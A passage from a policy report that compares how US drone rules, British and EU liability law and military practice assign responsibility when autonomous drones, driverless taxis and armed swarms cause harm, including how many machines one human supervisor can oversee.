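The FAA cannot waive the line-of-sight limit for a company that carries other people's goods for payment, so companies such as Amazon and Zipline have obtained air-carrier certificates under Part 135, the rules for small charter airlines. They have also obtained exemptions from requirements that make no sense for an aircraft with nobody on board. According to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026), seven drone companies have such certificates.

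The FAA deals with the control ratio in each company's approval, so there is no general American figure for delivery drones. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, which summarises Part 108 on flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), does not give one either. The FAA has allowed one light-show pilot to fly 18,825 drones, but that number is no guide for deliveries, because light-show drones all fly above a single site, while forty delivery drones may be approaching forty gardens with different obstacles.

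AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that this patchwork of waivers and exemptions has made it hard for companies to expand. The complaint is fair, because companies that want to do the same thing must each make the case from scratch. But individual review means that someone outside the company looks at the number of drones per pilot before flights begin.

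### Permits, certificates and two new jobs

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes Part 108 as a "corporate responsibility model". A company would apply for either a permit or a certificate. Permits would cover smaller, lower-risk operations, and the FAA could issue them quickly. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a permit would limit a delivery company to 100 drones and to less densely populated areas. Certificates would cover larger fleets and heavier or faster drones. The FAA would review these companies more thoroughly, and each would need a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

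The proposal replaces the pilot with an operations supervisor and flight coordinators. The operations supervisor is a manager responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. AirData, a company that sells drone software, describes this person as the final authority. Flight coordinators watch the drones and intervene if necessary, and each may oversee several drones. Despite the job titles, it is the flight coordinators who do the work this report has so far called supervision.

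Neither job would require an FAA pilot's licence. According to the training firm Pilot Institute, an operations supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and the company would decide whether the person was good enough. The company would also judge whether a coordinator can supervise drones. The Transportation Security Administration would screen people in both jobs for security risks, including by looking into their criminal records, possibly with a fingerprint check.

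| | Part 107 | Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the FAA for a flight | The remote pilot in command | Mainly the company |
| Who judges whether the person overseeing the drones is competent | The FAA, through a test | The company |
| Drones per person | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | Several, if the FAA accepts the company's plan |
| How that person intervenes | By directing the flight, by hand if necessary | By high-level commands |
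| What the FAA could suspend | The pilot's licence or the waiver | The company's permit or certificate |

The last row matters most after an accident. The FAA suspended the Orlando pilot's licence, but a coordinator would have no licence to suspend. The fact sheet lists no penalties, so the obvious step would be to act against the company's permit or certificate. Federal law also lets the FAA fine individuals for unsafe drone flights, and a coordinator who ignored an alarm might still face a penalty. The FAA could easily identify her, because the company would have to record which staff it assigned to each flight.

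The change would make less difference to someone injured by a drone, because American employers generally already have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. The fact sheet mentions no compulsory insurance or compensation scheme, so the injured person would normally still have to prove negligence or a defect. Under British and European law, strict liability can make such proof unnecessary.

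### Still a proposal in December 2026

In 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule and 16 months from the proposal to finish it. The FAA missed the first deadline by almost eleven months. The second falls on 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. On 10 July, the final text went to the White House office that reviews major regulations, and it was still there, unpublished, in early December. Part 107, the waivers and the individual exemptions therefore still apply.

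The final text may not differ much from the proposal. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, as saying that the public version is "very much what's coming". But he was describing the whole rule, and the proposal takes up 180 pages of the Federal Register, so the FAA could change the provisions on coordinators without contradicting him.

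### How many drones for each coordinator

The FAA would decide case by case whether a company could fly several drones at once. The company would probably propose a number, which the FAA would accept or reject. The fact sheet doesn't specify a maximum or a test that a company must pass. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* says the proposal would let one supervisor oversee a highly automated fleet in certain cases, such as after the system has passed a specific validation check. It also reports that experts found some of these distinctions inconsistent.

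The limit of 100 drones under a delivery permit applies to the whole company, so it does not set how many drones each coordinator may supervise. A company with 100 drones in the air could have five coordinators supervising 20 each, or two supervising 50 each.

A fan-out formula would not settle the question either, because a delivery drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts. Suppose a storm blocks all 40 of one coordinator's drones. Each has ten minutes of power to spare and needs two minutes of her attention, so she can deal with five. The other 35 have to turn back or land without her help, and the safe number of drones per coordinator depends mostly on how well they do that. The FAA should therefore ask to see what the drones do when no coordinator responds. It should also ask how often coordinators notice a drone that is flying smoothly to the wrong house, since a test of emergency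 landings would not show this.

Once flights begin, the company would have to report unplanned landings, loss of control or contact, and any operation that causes more than $500 of property damage. These reports would help the FAA decide whether a ratio of drones to coordinators is too high, but they would omit requests that a coordinator responded to late but without consequences. Flight records would supply some of the missing information. They include times and the names of assigned staff, so an investigator could work out how many drones a coordinator had at any moment, though it would be harder to establish what her screen showed.

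The fact sheet requires coordinators to "directly oversee" the drones but does not describe what they must be able to see. Some aircraft may not appear on their displays, and even an attentive coordinator cannot steer a drone away from a plane that neither she nor the drone can detect. The drones would detect other aircraft mainly from the positions those aircraft broadcast, and many gliders, crop-sprayers and older light aircraft broadcast nothing. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* describes a report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised this problem. AVweb adds that much of the equipment for detecting such aircraft is still too heavy, too expensive or too prone to interference.

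### Why the company should answer

The operating company chooses the software, the number of coordinators and the length of their shifts. A coordinator with forty drones and a long queue can't change any of these during a flight. If whoever has control should bear responsibility, most of it belongs to the company. The company also receives the profits and can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than anyone on the ground.

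Company responsibility also makes it easier to approve useful services. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects Part 108 to open up routine flights for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries, provided that the FAA gets the safety arrangements right. Many of these flights would be too expensive if every drone needed a licensed pilot. Letting one pilot supervise forty drones would be cheap for the company, but keeping her personally responsible for all of them would be very unfair.

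Whether the company then chooses a sensible ratio depends on how often it expects to be caught. If a company flies 100 drones for ten hours a day and pays coordinators $40 an hour, raising the ratio from 20 to 40 drones per coordinator saves $1 per drone-hour, or $365,000 a year. If the FAA responded to a serious failure by grounding the fleet for 60 days, at $20,000 a day in lost profit, the suspension would cost $1.2 million. But if the higher ratio led to only one extra suspension every ten years, the average cost would be $120,000 a year, and the company would still gain from the change. Claims from injured people would add to the cost, perhaps by enough to change the answer. Without them, the higher ratio would have to cause an extra suspension about once every three years to make the additional coordinators worth paying for.

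Responsibility may also be divided among several companies. Under the proposal, manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards and set operating limits for them. Automated data service providers, which could be separate businesses, would help keep drones away from each other and other aircraft. If a provider sends the wrong position for a helicopter, the operating company can say that it relied on a service the FAA had approved. That may be a reasonable defence, but somebody still has to explain the error to the people it harmed. The FAA would require the manufacturer and the data provider to keep records too, which should make it harder for each company to blame the others.

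### Who could refuse a flight

At US airlines, a licensed captain and a licensed dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for releasing a flight, and neither should release it if they think it unsafe. The FAA issues their licences, so either can tell a manager who pressures them that agreeing would put their licence at risk. A Part 108 coordinator would have no licence to cite. The operations supervisor has the authority to cancel flights, but the company would both appoint that person and judge whether they are qualified.

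In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Michelle Duquette, a former licensed dispatcher, calls for greater accountability from anyone who makes operational decisions about drones. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 but add a category of low-risk flights, each the responsibility of a certified pilot who would fly by hand or use a simple programmed route. This would suit a surveyor who maps one quarry at a time, but it would do little for a delivery coordinator with forty drones, who needs the power to refuse a flight more than the surveyor does.

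A licence alone is not enough. The Orlando pilot had one and could have delayed the show, but went ahead. A better safeguard might be a rule that lets any coordinator stop flights or refuse more drones without losing pay or her job, and requires the company to report each refusal to the FAA. The company would remain responsible for the number of drones per coordinator, and the FAA would be warned when coordinators thought that number was too high.

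Commenters also objected that coordinators could give only high-level commands and could not take manual control, according to DLA Piper's (2025) October review of the comments. In most emergencies, though, a command to hold, turn back or land would be safer than manual control. A coordinator steering one drone by hand would leave the other 39 unattended, and she would be flying by camera over a connection that may be slow. The lack of manual control would matter more if a software failure also affected those commands, or if the software did not recognise the only safe landing place.

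In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same crane boom in Arizona a few minutes apart. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) cited the crashes as evidence that collision-avoidance technology is less mature than the FAA assumes. The crashes also show that a coordinator would gain little from being able to steer. A few minutes was long enough to stop the second drone with a single command, but only for someone who knew that the first had crashed and that the second was on the same route. Amazon was flying under the existing system, which requires certified pilots, so a licence did not guarantee that knowledge.

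Pilots' organisations have focused on the danger to pilots. Daleo (2026), in *The Great Drone Debate*, contrasts the promise of Part 108 with fears about safety, and reports in an earlier article that AOPA and the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, believe the proposal would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. In some areas, an aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. Pilots who get nothing from drone delivery would therefore have to buy a transmitter or look out for a small drone that is very hard to see from a cockpit. AOPA also argues that more than 17,000 aircraft have no electrical system and cannot carry the standard equipment. According to AOPA, its airspace director, Jim McClay, wants drone operators to accept "a shared responsibility to see or detect and avoid all manned aircraft".

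Portable transmitters may still be a cheaper way to prevent collisions than better sensors on every drone. If so, the drone companies could pay for them, since they gain most from the flights. AOPA has suggested that the FAA subsidise the transmitters, which would move the cost to taxpayers.

### How the FAA has answered so far

In its proposal, the FAA's main answer to the objection about pilots is that their role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous, and that the industry relies on technology partly because nobody on board can take charge (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). That justifies dropping tests of skills coordinators will never use, but not dropping tests altogether, because supervising forty drones is also a skill, and the fan-out experiments suggest that people get worse at it as the number of robots grows. The FAA could replace the pilot's test with one on queues, alarms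 and shared failures.

The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) bases how closely the agency supervises a company on the risk to the public, which explains why small permit holders would face fewer checks than certificate holders. This is sensible for a company that inspects remote pipelines with two drones, but less convincing for a delivery company with 100 drones under a permit, since one coordinator there could be responsible for as many drones as a coordinator at a much larger firm.

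In January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period for the right-of-way rules and for the devices that broadcast an aircraft's position, but not for the qualifications of coordinators or the number of drones each may oversee. That suggests it expected to keep the two new roles roughly as they were. It will have to respond to the significant objections when it publishes the final rule. *Part 108* (Huber, 2025) counts nearly 3,100 comments from the first round. The Federal Register's data list 1,025,014 (FAA, 2025), a total that probably includes bulk submissions.

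## British and European law: who pays when no driver or operator is at fault

The American drone proposal would make the operating company answer to the regulator, but a person hit by a drone would usually still have to prove negligence or a defect. Under British law, a person hit by a driverless car does not have to prove either. The car's insurer pays them first, and the companies then settle who should bear the loss. European Union law still requires an injured person to show that a product was defective, though it has made this much easier.

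To compare British and European law, suppose that in 2028 a driverless taxi in Manchester turns left across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist, breaking her leg and crushing her £900 bicycle. The car then blocks the tram tracks for 40 minutes, delaying 100 passengers while two police officers direct traffic. The operating company runs 200 of these taxis but bought the driving software from another firm. One supervisor was handling requests from 40 of the cars. This car sent no request before the collision because its software had misjudged the cyclist's speed and detected no problem. Neither the supervisor nor the cyclist did anything wrong.

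### The insurer pays first

Under Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting injuries and property damage. A cyclist hit by an automated taxi would have to show that the taxi was driving itself and at least partly caused the collision, but not that anybody was careless or that the software was faulty.

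If she had been riding without lights, a court could reduce the payment. The court would treat the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault and compare that with hers. If her damages were £60,000 and she bore a quarter of the fault, she would receive £45,000. This legal fiction lets a court divide fault between a person and a machine without finding someone to blame for what the machine did.

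Once the insurer has settled, it can claim the money back from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, but it faces the same difficulties she would have faced. To recover from the software firm, it would have to prove negligence, or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. If it can't, it bears the loss and will probably pass it on to the operating company through higher premiums. The cyclist therefore does not have to wait while the companies, which can afford lawyers and engineers, argue about fault.

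The insurer will need the car's records, which may be almost the only evidence besides the cyclist's account. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, describes a recommendation by the Law Commissions that companies keep such data for 39 months. That covers the three-year limit for bringing an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data. The government accepts that insurers should receive the data they need to decide claims fairly, but has not yet required companies to hand it over. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls access to data one of the most significant unresolved issues.

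### Who answers for the driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility for the taxi between two companies. The "authorised self-driving entity", here probably the software firm, must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. Because nobody inside is in charge, a licensed operator, here the operating company, must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The left turn would be the software firm's responsibility, and the 40 minutes on the tram tracks would mostly be the operating company's. One company can hold both roles, as Waymo presumably would. Using a driverless car without a licensed operator is a crime that carries up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills someone.

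Responsibility is harder to divide when both companies contribute to a failure. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a hypothetical self-driving lorry that returns to its depot with mud over a forward-facing sensor. Nobody checks the sensor before the lorry leaves again, and the lorry fails to detect another vehicle correctly. The fleet's managers should have cleaned the sensor, but they could reply that the software should have prevented the lorry from starting. Under the 2024 Act, the government cannot penalise the self-driving entity for a traffic offence that the licensed operator's failure wholly caused. If the software should also have detected the mud, the government could act against both companies.

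Some self-driving cars will have a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, she commits no offence for how it drives. She loses this protection if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't do so in time, or if she deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. She also remains responsible for tolls and for where she parks. The Act sets no minimum time for taking over, but the Department for Transport points to a United Nations rule on lane-keeping systems that allows at least ten seconds. That is far more warning than Uber's test car gave its safety driver in Tempe.

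Even so, this immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez. It applies only to cars that the government has authorised as able to drive safely without anyone watching the road and ready to intervene, and Uber's test car relied on her to do both. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that Uber began offering passengers rides in Wayve cars with safety drivers in London in September 2026, and the immunity would not protect those drivers either. Parliament has therefore removed one moral crumple zone from authorised cars, but not from the testing that comes before authorisation.

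The immunity also covers only a person inside the car. A remote supervisor who only advises the software isn't driving, so few driving offences could apply to her. If someone died, prosecutors could still consider a general offence such as gross negligence manslaughter. A supervisor overseeing thirty-nine other cars would have a strong defence, but she would have to argue it in court.

### No limit yet on cars per supervisor

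Most of this scheme has not started yet. Ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The draft would require cars to drive as safely as a careful and competent human, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (October 2026) by techUK, a technology trade body. techUK expects a consultation on the rest of the rules around the turn of the year. The government aims to have the whole framework working in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. From 7 January 2027, it will be an offence to market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has authorised it, as Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) explains.

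The government has not yet proposed a limit on how many vehicles a remote assistant may support at once. In its call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the Department for Transport asked what should determine that number, but did not suggest a way to calculate it. It also asked about remote assistants' training, hours and working conditions. The department would let an operating company contract out remote work, but the company would remain legally responsible for overseeing journeys.

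The department holds that remote advice should never be critical to safety and that the software should always have final responsibility for how the car drives. This is a third option besides comprehension and coverage, because the car is meant to be safe whether or not the supervisor understands what it is doing. It is the right approach for the left turn in Manchester. No supervisor of forty cars could have stopped the taxi in time, so extra staff would not have helped the cyclist.

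Extra staff could have made a large difference to the tram passengers, though. A car that waits on the tracks for advice may hit no one, as was true of many of the stalled cars in San Francisco, but it still blocks the tram. The call for evidence opened sixteen days before that blackout, which may be why its questions cover supervisors' normal work and not a surge in requests. The 2024 Act gives ministers a good basis for a better rule. Since a licensed operator must respond to problems, ministers could require it to clear a blocked road within a set time, even when many of its cars need help at once. The company could then decide how many supervisors that takes.

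Cities will have more influence than San Francisco has. Eastern Eye reports that Transport for London can give or refuse consent for a driverless taxi service, though it cannot license or directly manage one. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants the power to cap the number of cars. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) lists interaction with the emergency services among the criteria for consent. If London can attach conditions to its consent or credibly threaten to refuse it, it could ask for evidence about stalled cars before a service reaches its streets, which San Francisco could not do.

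### The same collision in Lyon

If the taxi hit the cyclist in Lyon instead, she could probably claim from its insurer under French traffic law, which compensates injured cyclists almost regardless of fault. She could also claim from the manufacturer under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), and an insurer that had paid her could take over that claim. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must adopt it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A taxi sold in November 2026 would generally stay under the previous directive, from 1985, even if it hit someone years later.

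The 1985 directive was written when most products were physical objects, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it covered software. As Pliauskaite (2024) explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, the new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether the maker builds it into a machine, sells it separately or provides it as an online service. The cyclist could therefore claim directly from the firm that wrote the driving software. If the Orlando drone show had taken place in the EU under these rules, the injured boy's family could have made the same kind of claim against the Latvian company behind the flight software.

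She would still have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But if she can show her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the taxi's logs. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present evidence such as sensor readings and software records in a form she can easily understand.

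Courts must also presume a defect in some cases. Chambers' *Defective by design* lists three: when the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, and when the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. Courts must also presume a defect in a complex product if proof would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and the cyclist shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

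A taxi that drove onto the pavement for no reason would obviously have malfunctioned, but human drivers also turn across cyclists by mistake, so the court would have to decide whether the taxi was as safe as people are entitled to expect. If the software caused half as many injuries per mile as human drivers, the company would argue that it was safe, and the cyclist would argue that a careful driver would have seen her. The test can support either argument, so she might lose, whereas in Britain her payment would not depend on whether the taxi met that test.

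The difference is greatest when a machine works as it should. The drone that swerved to avoid an aircraft had no obvious defect, so the person it wounded would probably get nothing under the directive, because strict liability for products still depends on a defect. Britain has a more generous rule for aircraft, which lawyers generally take to include drones. Under the Civil Aviation Act 1982, the owner must usually pay for damage on the ground even if no one proves negligence or a defect.

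The directive deals better with machines that learn. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. It is also liable for defects in its updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can limit this defence. There may therefore still be cases where nobody can be blamed, which Andreas Matthias described as a responsibility gap, but the injured person should seldom go without compensation.

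Only people can claim under the directive, not companies or public bodies. They can claim only for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data, but not for the defective product itself or anything used only for work. The cyclist could claim for her bicycle if she also rode it at weekends, but a courier could not claim for a bicycle used only for deliveries. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so neither the tram passengers nor the tram company could claim for the delay.

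### The operating company and the abandoned AI liability law

The directive covers manufacturers, importers and, in some cases, sellers. It does not usually cover a company that only operates the taxis, unless that company has substantially modified them. Suppose the software had detected the cyclist lying in the road and requested help, but nobody responded for twenty minutes because the company had too few supervisors, and the delay made her injury worse. A shortage of staff isn't a defect in the car, so she would have nobody to sue for the delay under the directive. She would probably have to prove under national law that the operating company was negligent.

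The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. The claimant would still have had to prove fault, so the proposal would not have created strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

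The withdrawal affects claims about supervision more than claims about software. The directive makes it easier for a claimant to get a software maker's logs, but not to find out how many cars each supervisor had or how long requests were waiting. Those facts are often the best evidence about the operating company's choices. National courts may order the company to disclose them, but the courts' powers to do so vary.

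### Article 14 and the duty to design for oversight

The EU also has a rule that applies before anyone is hurt. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

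This comes much closer to requiring comprehension than the British rules do. A stop button alone would not be enough, because the supervisor must also know when to press it. But the Act sets no control ratio. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a company could still argue that one person can effectively oversee forty robots. The fan-out experiments suggest that regulators should ask for evidence of such a claim. Researchers have used firefighting robots to study whether people can provide the oversight that the law assumes.

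However, Article 14 will not apply directly to the taxi in Lyon. For cars and civilian drones, the AI Act mostly leaves safety requirements to existing vehicle and aviation law. The Commission must take Article 14 into account when it develops that law. The article will apply directly to some software used alongside robots, such as a system that decides which emergency calls should get help first. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

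The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need approval under other EU safety laws. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but in the meantime they can settle on displays and staffing levels that they will later be reluctant to change.

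Once Article 14 applies, it could also help injured people win compensation, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the directive's presumption of a defect. A provider whose system gave its supervisor no way to notice a failure might therefore face a fine as well as a claim that is easier for the victim to prove.

### Testing strict liability against the whole collision

The best argument for strict liability is that nobody has to identify a careless person before the cyclist can pay her bills. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm in ways that a court would find hard to assess, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company that is liable only for negligence can stop at the precautions a court would expect, and courts seldom ask whether it should have run fewer cars. A company that must pay for every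 injury it causes has to consider running fewer cars too. The same reasoning applies to the number of cars per supervisor, since a judge would struggle to decide whether assigning forty instead of thirty was careless.

That incentive depends on the cost reaching the company that can prevent the harm. An insurer can raise the premium of a taxi fleet that has many accidents. But if the accidents come from a flaw in software that twenty fleets use, and none of their insurers can prove a defect, the software firm pays for none of the injuries. It may lose customers, though perhaps only after many collisions. Cheap access to the cars' data would make it easier for insurers to recover the money from the firm that could fix the flaw.

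Strict liability can also put a safer technology at a disadvantage if human drivers pay only when they are negligent. Suppose human taxi drivers injure 100 people a year and are negligent in 70 of those cases. A driverless fleet doing the same work injures 80 people and compensates all of them, so it pays more even though it injures fewer people. This is a reason to apply the same rule to both kinds of taxi, not to leave the 80 people uncompensated.

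The law is weaker on delay and public labour. The 100 tram passengers lost about 67 hours between them. At £12 an hour, that comes to about £800, or £8 each, which nobody would go to court over. Neither the 2018 Act nor the EU directive covers delay anyway, but the 2024 Act might. If a company breaks a regulatory requirement, or one of its cars commits a traffic offence, the government can issue a redress notice ordering the company to make up for any "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" to road users. Those users include people carrying out legal duties in relation to roads, which probably covers the two police officers.

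| Loss in the collision | Insurer under the 2018 Act | Redress notice under the 2024 Act | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist's broken leg | Pays | Possible after a breach or offence | Covered if the product was defective |
| Her bicycle | Pays | Possible after a breach or offence | Covered if defective, unless she used it only for work |
| The passengers' delay | Does not pay | Possible after a breach or offence | Not covered |
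| The officers' time | Does not pay | Possible after a breach or offence | Not covered |

A redress notice requires a breach or an offence, so it isn't strict liability. A car is supposed to stop after a collision, so it would probably break no rule by staying on the tracks for the first few minutes. The passengers' chances of redress would depend on whether the operating company's licence required it to move the car quickly. Somebody in government would also have to think an £800 loss worth pursuing. Notices will probably be more useful after a failure like the San Francisco blackout, when a single cause leads to thousands of small losses and a lot of emergency work.

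Leaving these costs out can change what a company does. Suppose extra supervisors would cost a fleet £400,000 a year and prevent £300,000 of injury and property damage, £130,000 of delay and £20,000 of public labour. Hiring them is worthwhile for the city because they would prevent £450,000 of harm. But a company that pays only for injuries and property damage would spend £400,000 to save £300,000, so it won't hire them. A fee for each long obstruction could make the company pay for delay and public labour too, without requiring every passenger to prove a loss.

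Strict liability does not improve answerability either, and may even make an explanation less likely, since the cyclist can be compensated without anyone establishing what went wrong. The insurer may find out while trying to recover its costs, but it has no general duty to tell her. The 2024 Act partly makes up for this by providing for inspectors who will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. Companies can be prosecuted for giving false safety information or withholding information the law requires, and so can senior managers who consented.

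The inspectors will serve public safety, though, and are unlikely to investigate every injury. For ordinary collisions, Britain could borrow from the EU directive and give injured people a right to the relevant records in a form they can understand, even if they have already been compensated. The insurer will often need much of the same material to claim against the software firm, so making it readable for the injured person should add little to the cost.

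## Armed drone swarms: who answers for a killing that nobody chose

A cyclist hit by a driverless taxi in Manchester can claim from an insurer without proving that anyone was careless, but the family of a civilian killed in a drone strike usually has nobody to claim from. The United States, for example, generally rejects claims for combat damage abroad, and its forces may offer condolence payments but don't have to. When compensation is this uncertain, it matters more that someone explains the death and takes the blame if it was wrongful. Drones that coordinate their own attacks could make both less likely.

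### What Ukrainian forces have used

Russia and Ukraine both launch many drones at once, but a mass launch isn't necessarily a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war because people routinely apply it to mass attacks by Russian Shahed drones, which generally fly routes that someone set before launch.

Ukraine wants real swarms mainly because it is short of soldiers. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. The article describes Pasika, a system made by the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering. Its drones find their own way to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until a soldier orders them to strike targets he has identified. A soldier in Ukraine's National Guard says Pasika has been highly effective against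 massed Russian assaults. His account is better evidence than the manufacturer's, but it doesn't show how often the drones hit the wrong target.

Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout drone and two bombers under a single supervisor. The supervisor found a target with the scout, and the bombers attacked it automatically. The company says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Its American chief executive, Alex Fink, dates its first use in combat to April 2024, in an interview for The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*. He also co-wrote an article in *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) which says that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in these claims.

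Ukrainian officials were more cautious when they spoke to the same reporters in May 2026. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, said swarms were in the testing phase, and a deputy commander-in-chief said existing projects were not large-scale. Yaroslav Azhnyuk called swarms "totally overhyped", though he too has a commercial interest, since his company makes other kinds of drone autonomy.

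In August 2026, *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, was assigning a raid of five bombers to one pilot. Russia claims much larger swarms. According to TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*, the Russian defence ministry's magazine described groups of 20 to 30 attack drones that divided up the roles of scout, decoy and bomber. The Russian state owns both TASS and the magazine, and no independent source has confirmed the claim.

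| System | Drones acting together | People directing them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika | Several | Not reported | A soldier's account of combat use |
| Swarmer, in combat | 3 | 1 | Press reports |
| Swarmer, in tests | Up to 25 | Not reported | The company's claim |
| Lasar's Group | 5 | 1 | A press report |
| Russian Geran-2 | 20 to 30 | Not reported | A Russian military magazine |

The reported numbers of drones per person are therefore three and five, far fewer than the hundred robots at Fort Campbell. These figures also leave out everyone except the person in control. If each of five drones needed six people, one of them a pilot, a raid would take 30 people. Replacing the five pilots with one would still leave 26. Swarms will save many soldiers only if launching, repairing and rearming the drones also takes fewer people.

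People still choose the targets in the Ukrainian systems that makers or users have described. Swarmer's drones either wait for a human pilot to carry out the attack or strike a target that a human has selected. Fink says the technology is not ready to decide what counts as a valid target. The software handles the route, the spacing between drones and, in some systems, the final approach. However, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that public information doesn't always establish how far a human was involved in a particular attack.

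### What the Pentagon is planning

The American swarm at Fort Campbell was unarmed, and since then the Pentagon has published more about its plans than about swarms in use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command is still only a concept, and the Pentagon aims to establish it by October 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026). The officials planning it issued a memo with near-term deadlines exactly two months after the announcement (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Neither the announcement nor Greenberg Traurig's account gives a number of drones per person.

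There is more public information about which decisions humans may stop making. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. At present, a human initiates each action, but the doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice.

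### A van on farmland

Suppose a commander approves a twenty-minute attack on an area of farmland measuring two kilometres by one. Twelve drones search it for army trucks and attack any they identify, without a person approving each target. One hits a farmer's van and kills him. The commander had good intelligence that civilians had left. The engineers had tested the drones thoroughly and reported their error rate honestly. The supervisor had a stop button, but only four seconds passed between the drone's choice of target and the impact. These drones have more autonomy than the Ukrainian systems, in which a person would have picked out the van.

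Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) was about learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a death only if that person knew enough, and had enough control, to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns or selects its own targets can act in ways that nobody who built or used it could predict or prevent.
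3. It is unfair to blame the programmers for such an act if they were open about the machine's limits.
4. It is also unfair to blame the commander, because her orders did not determine which target the machine chose.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Some killings therefore leave nobody whom it is fair to blame.
7. Fighting a war justly requires that someone be responsible for each death.
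8. Using such machines in war is therefore wrong.

Matthias did not take the last two steps. He thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility would not cover them.

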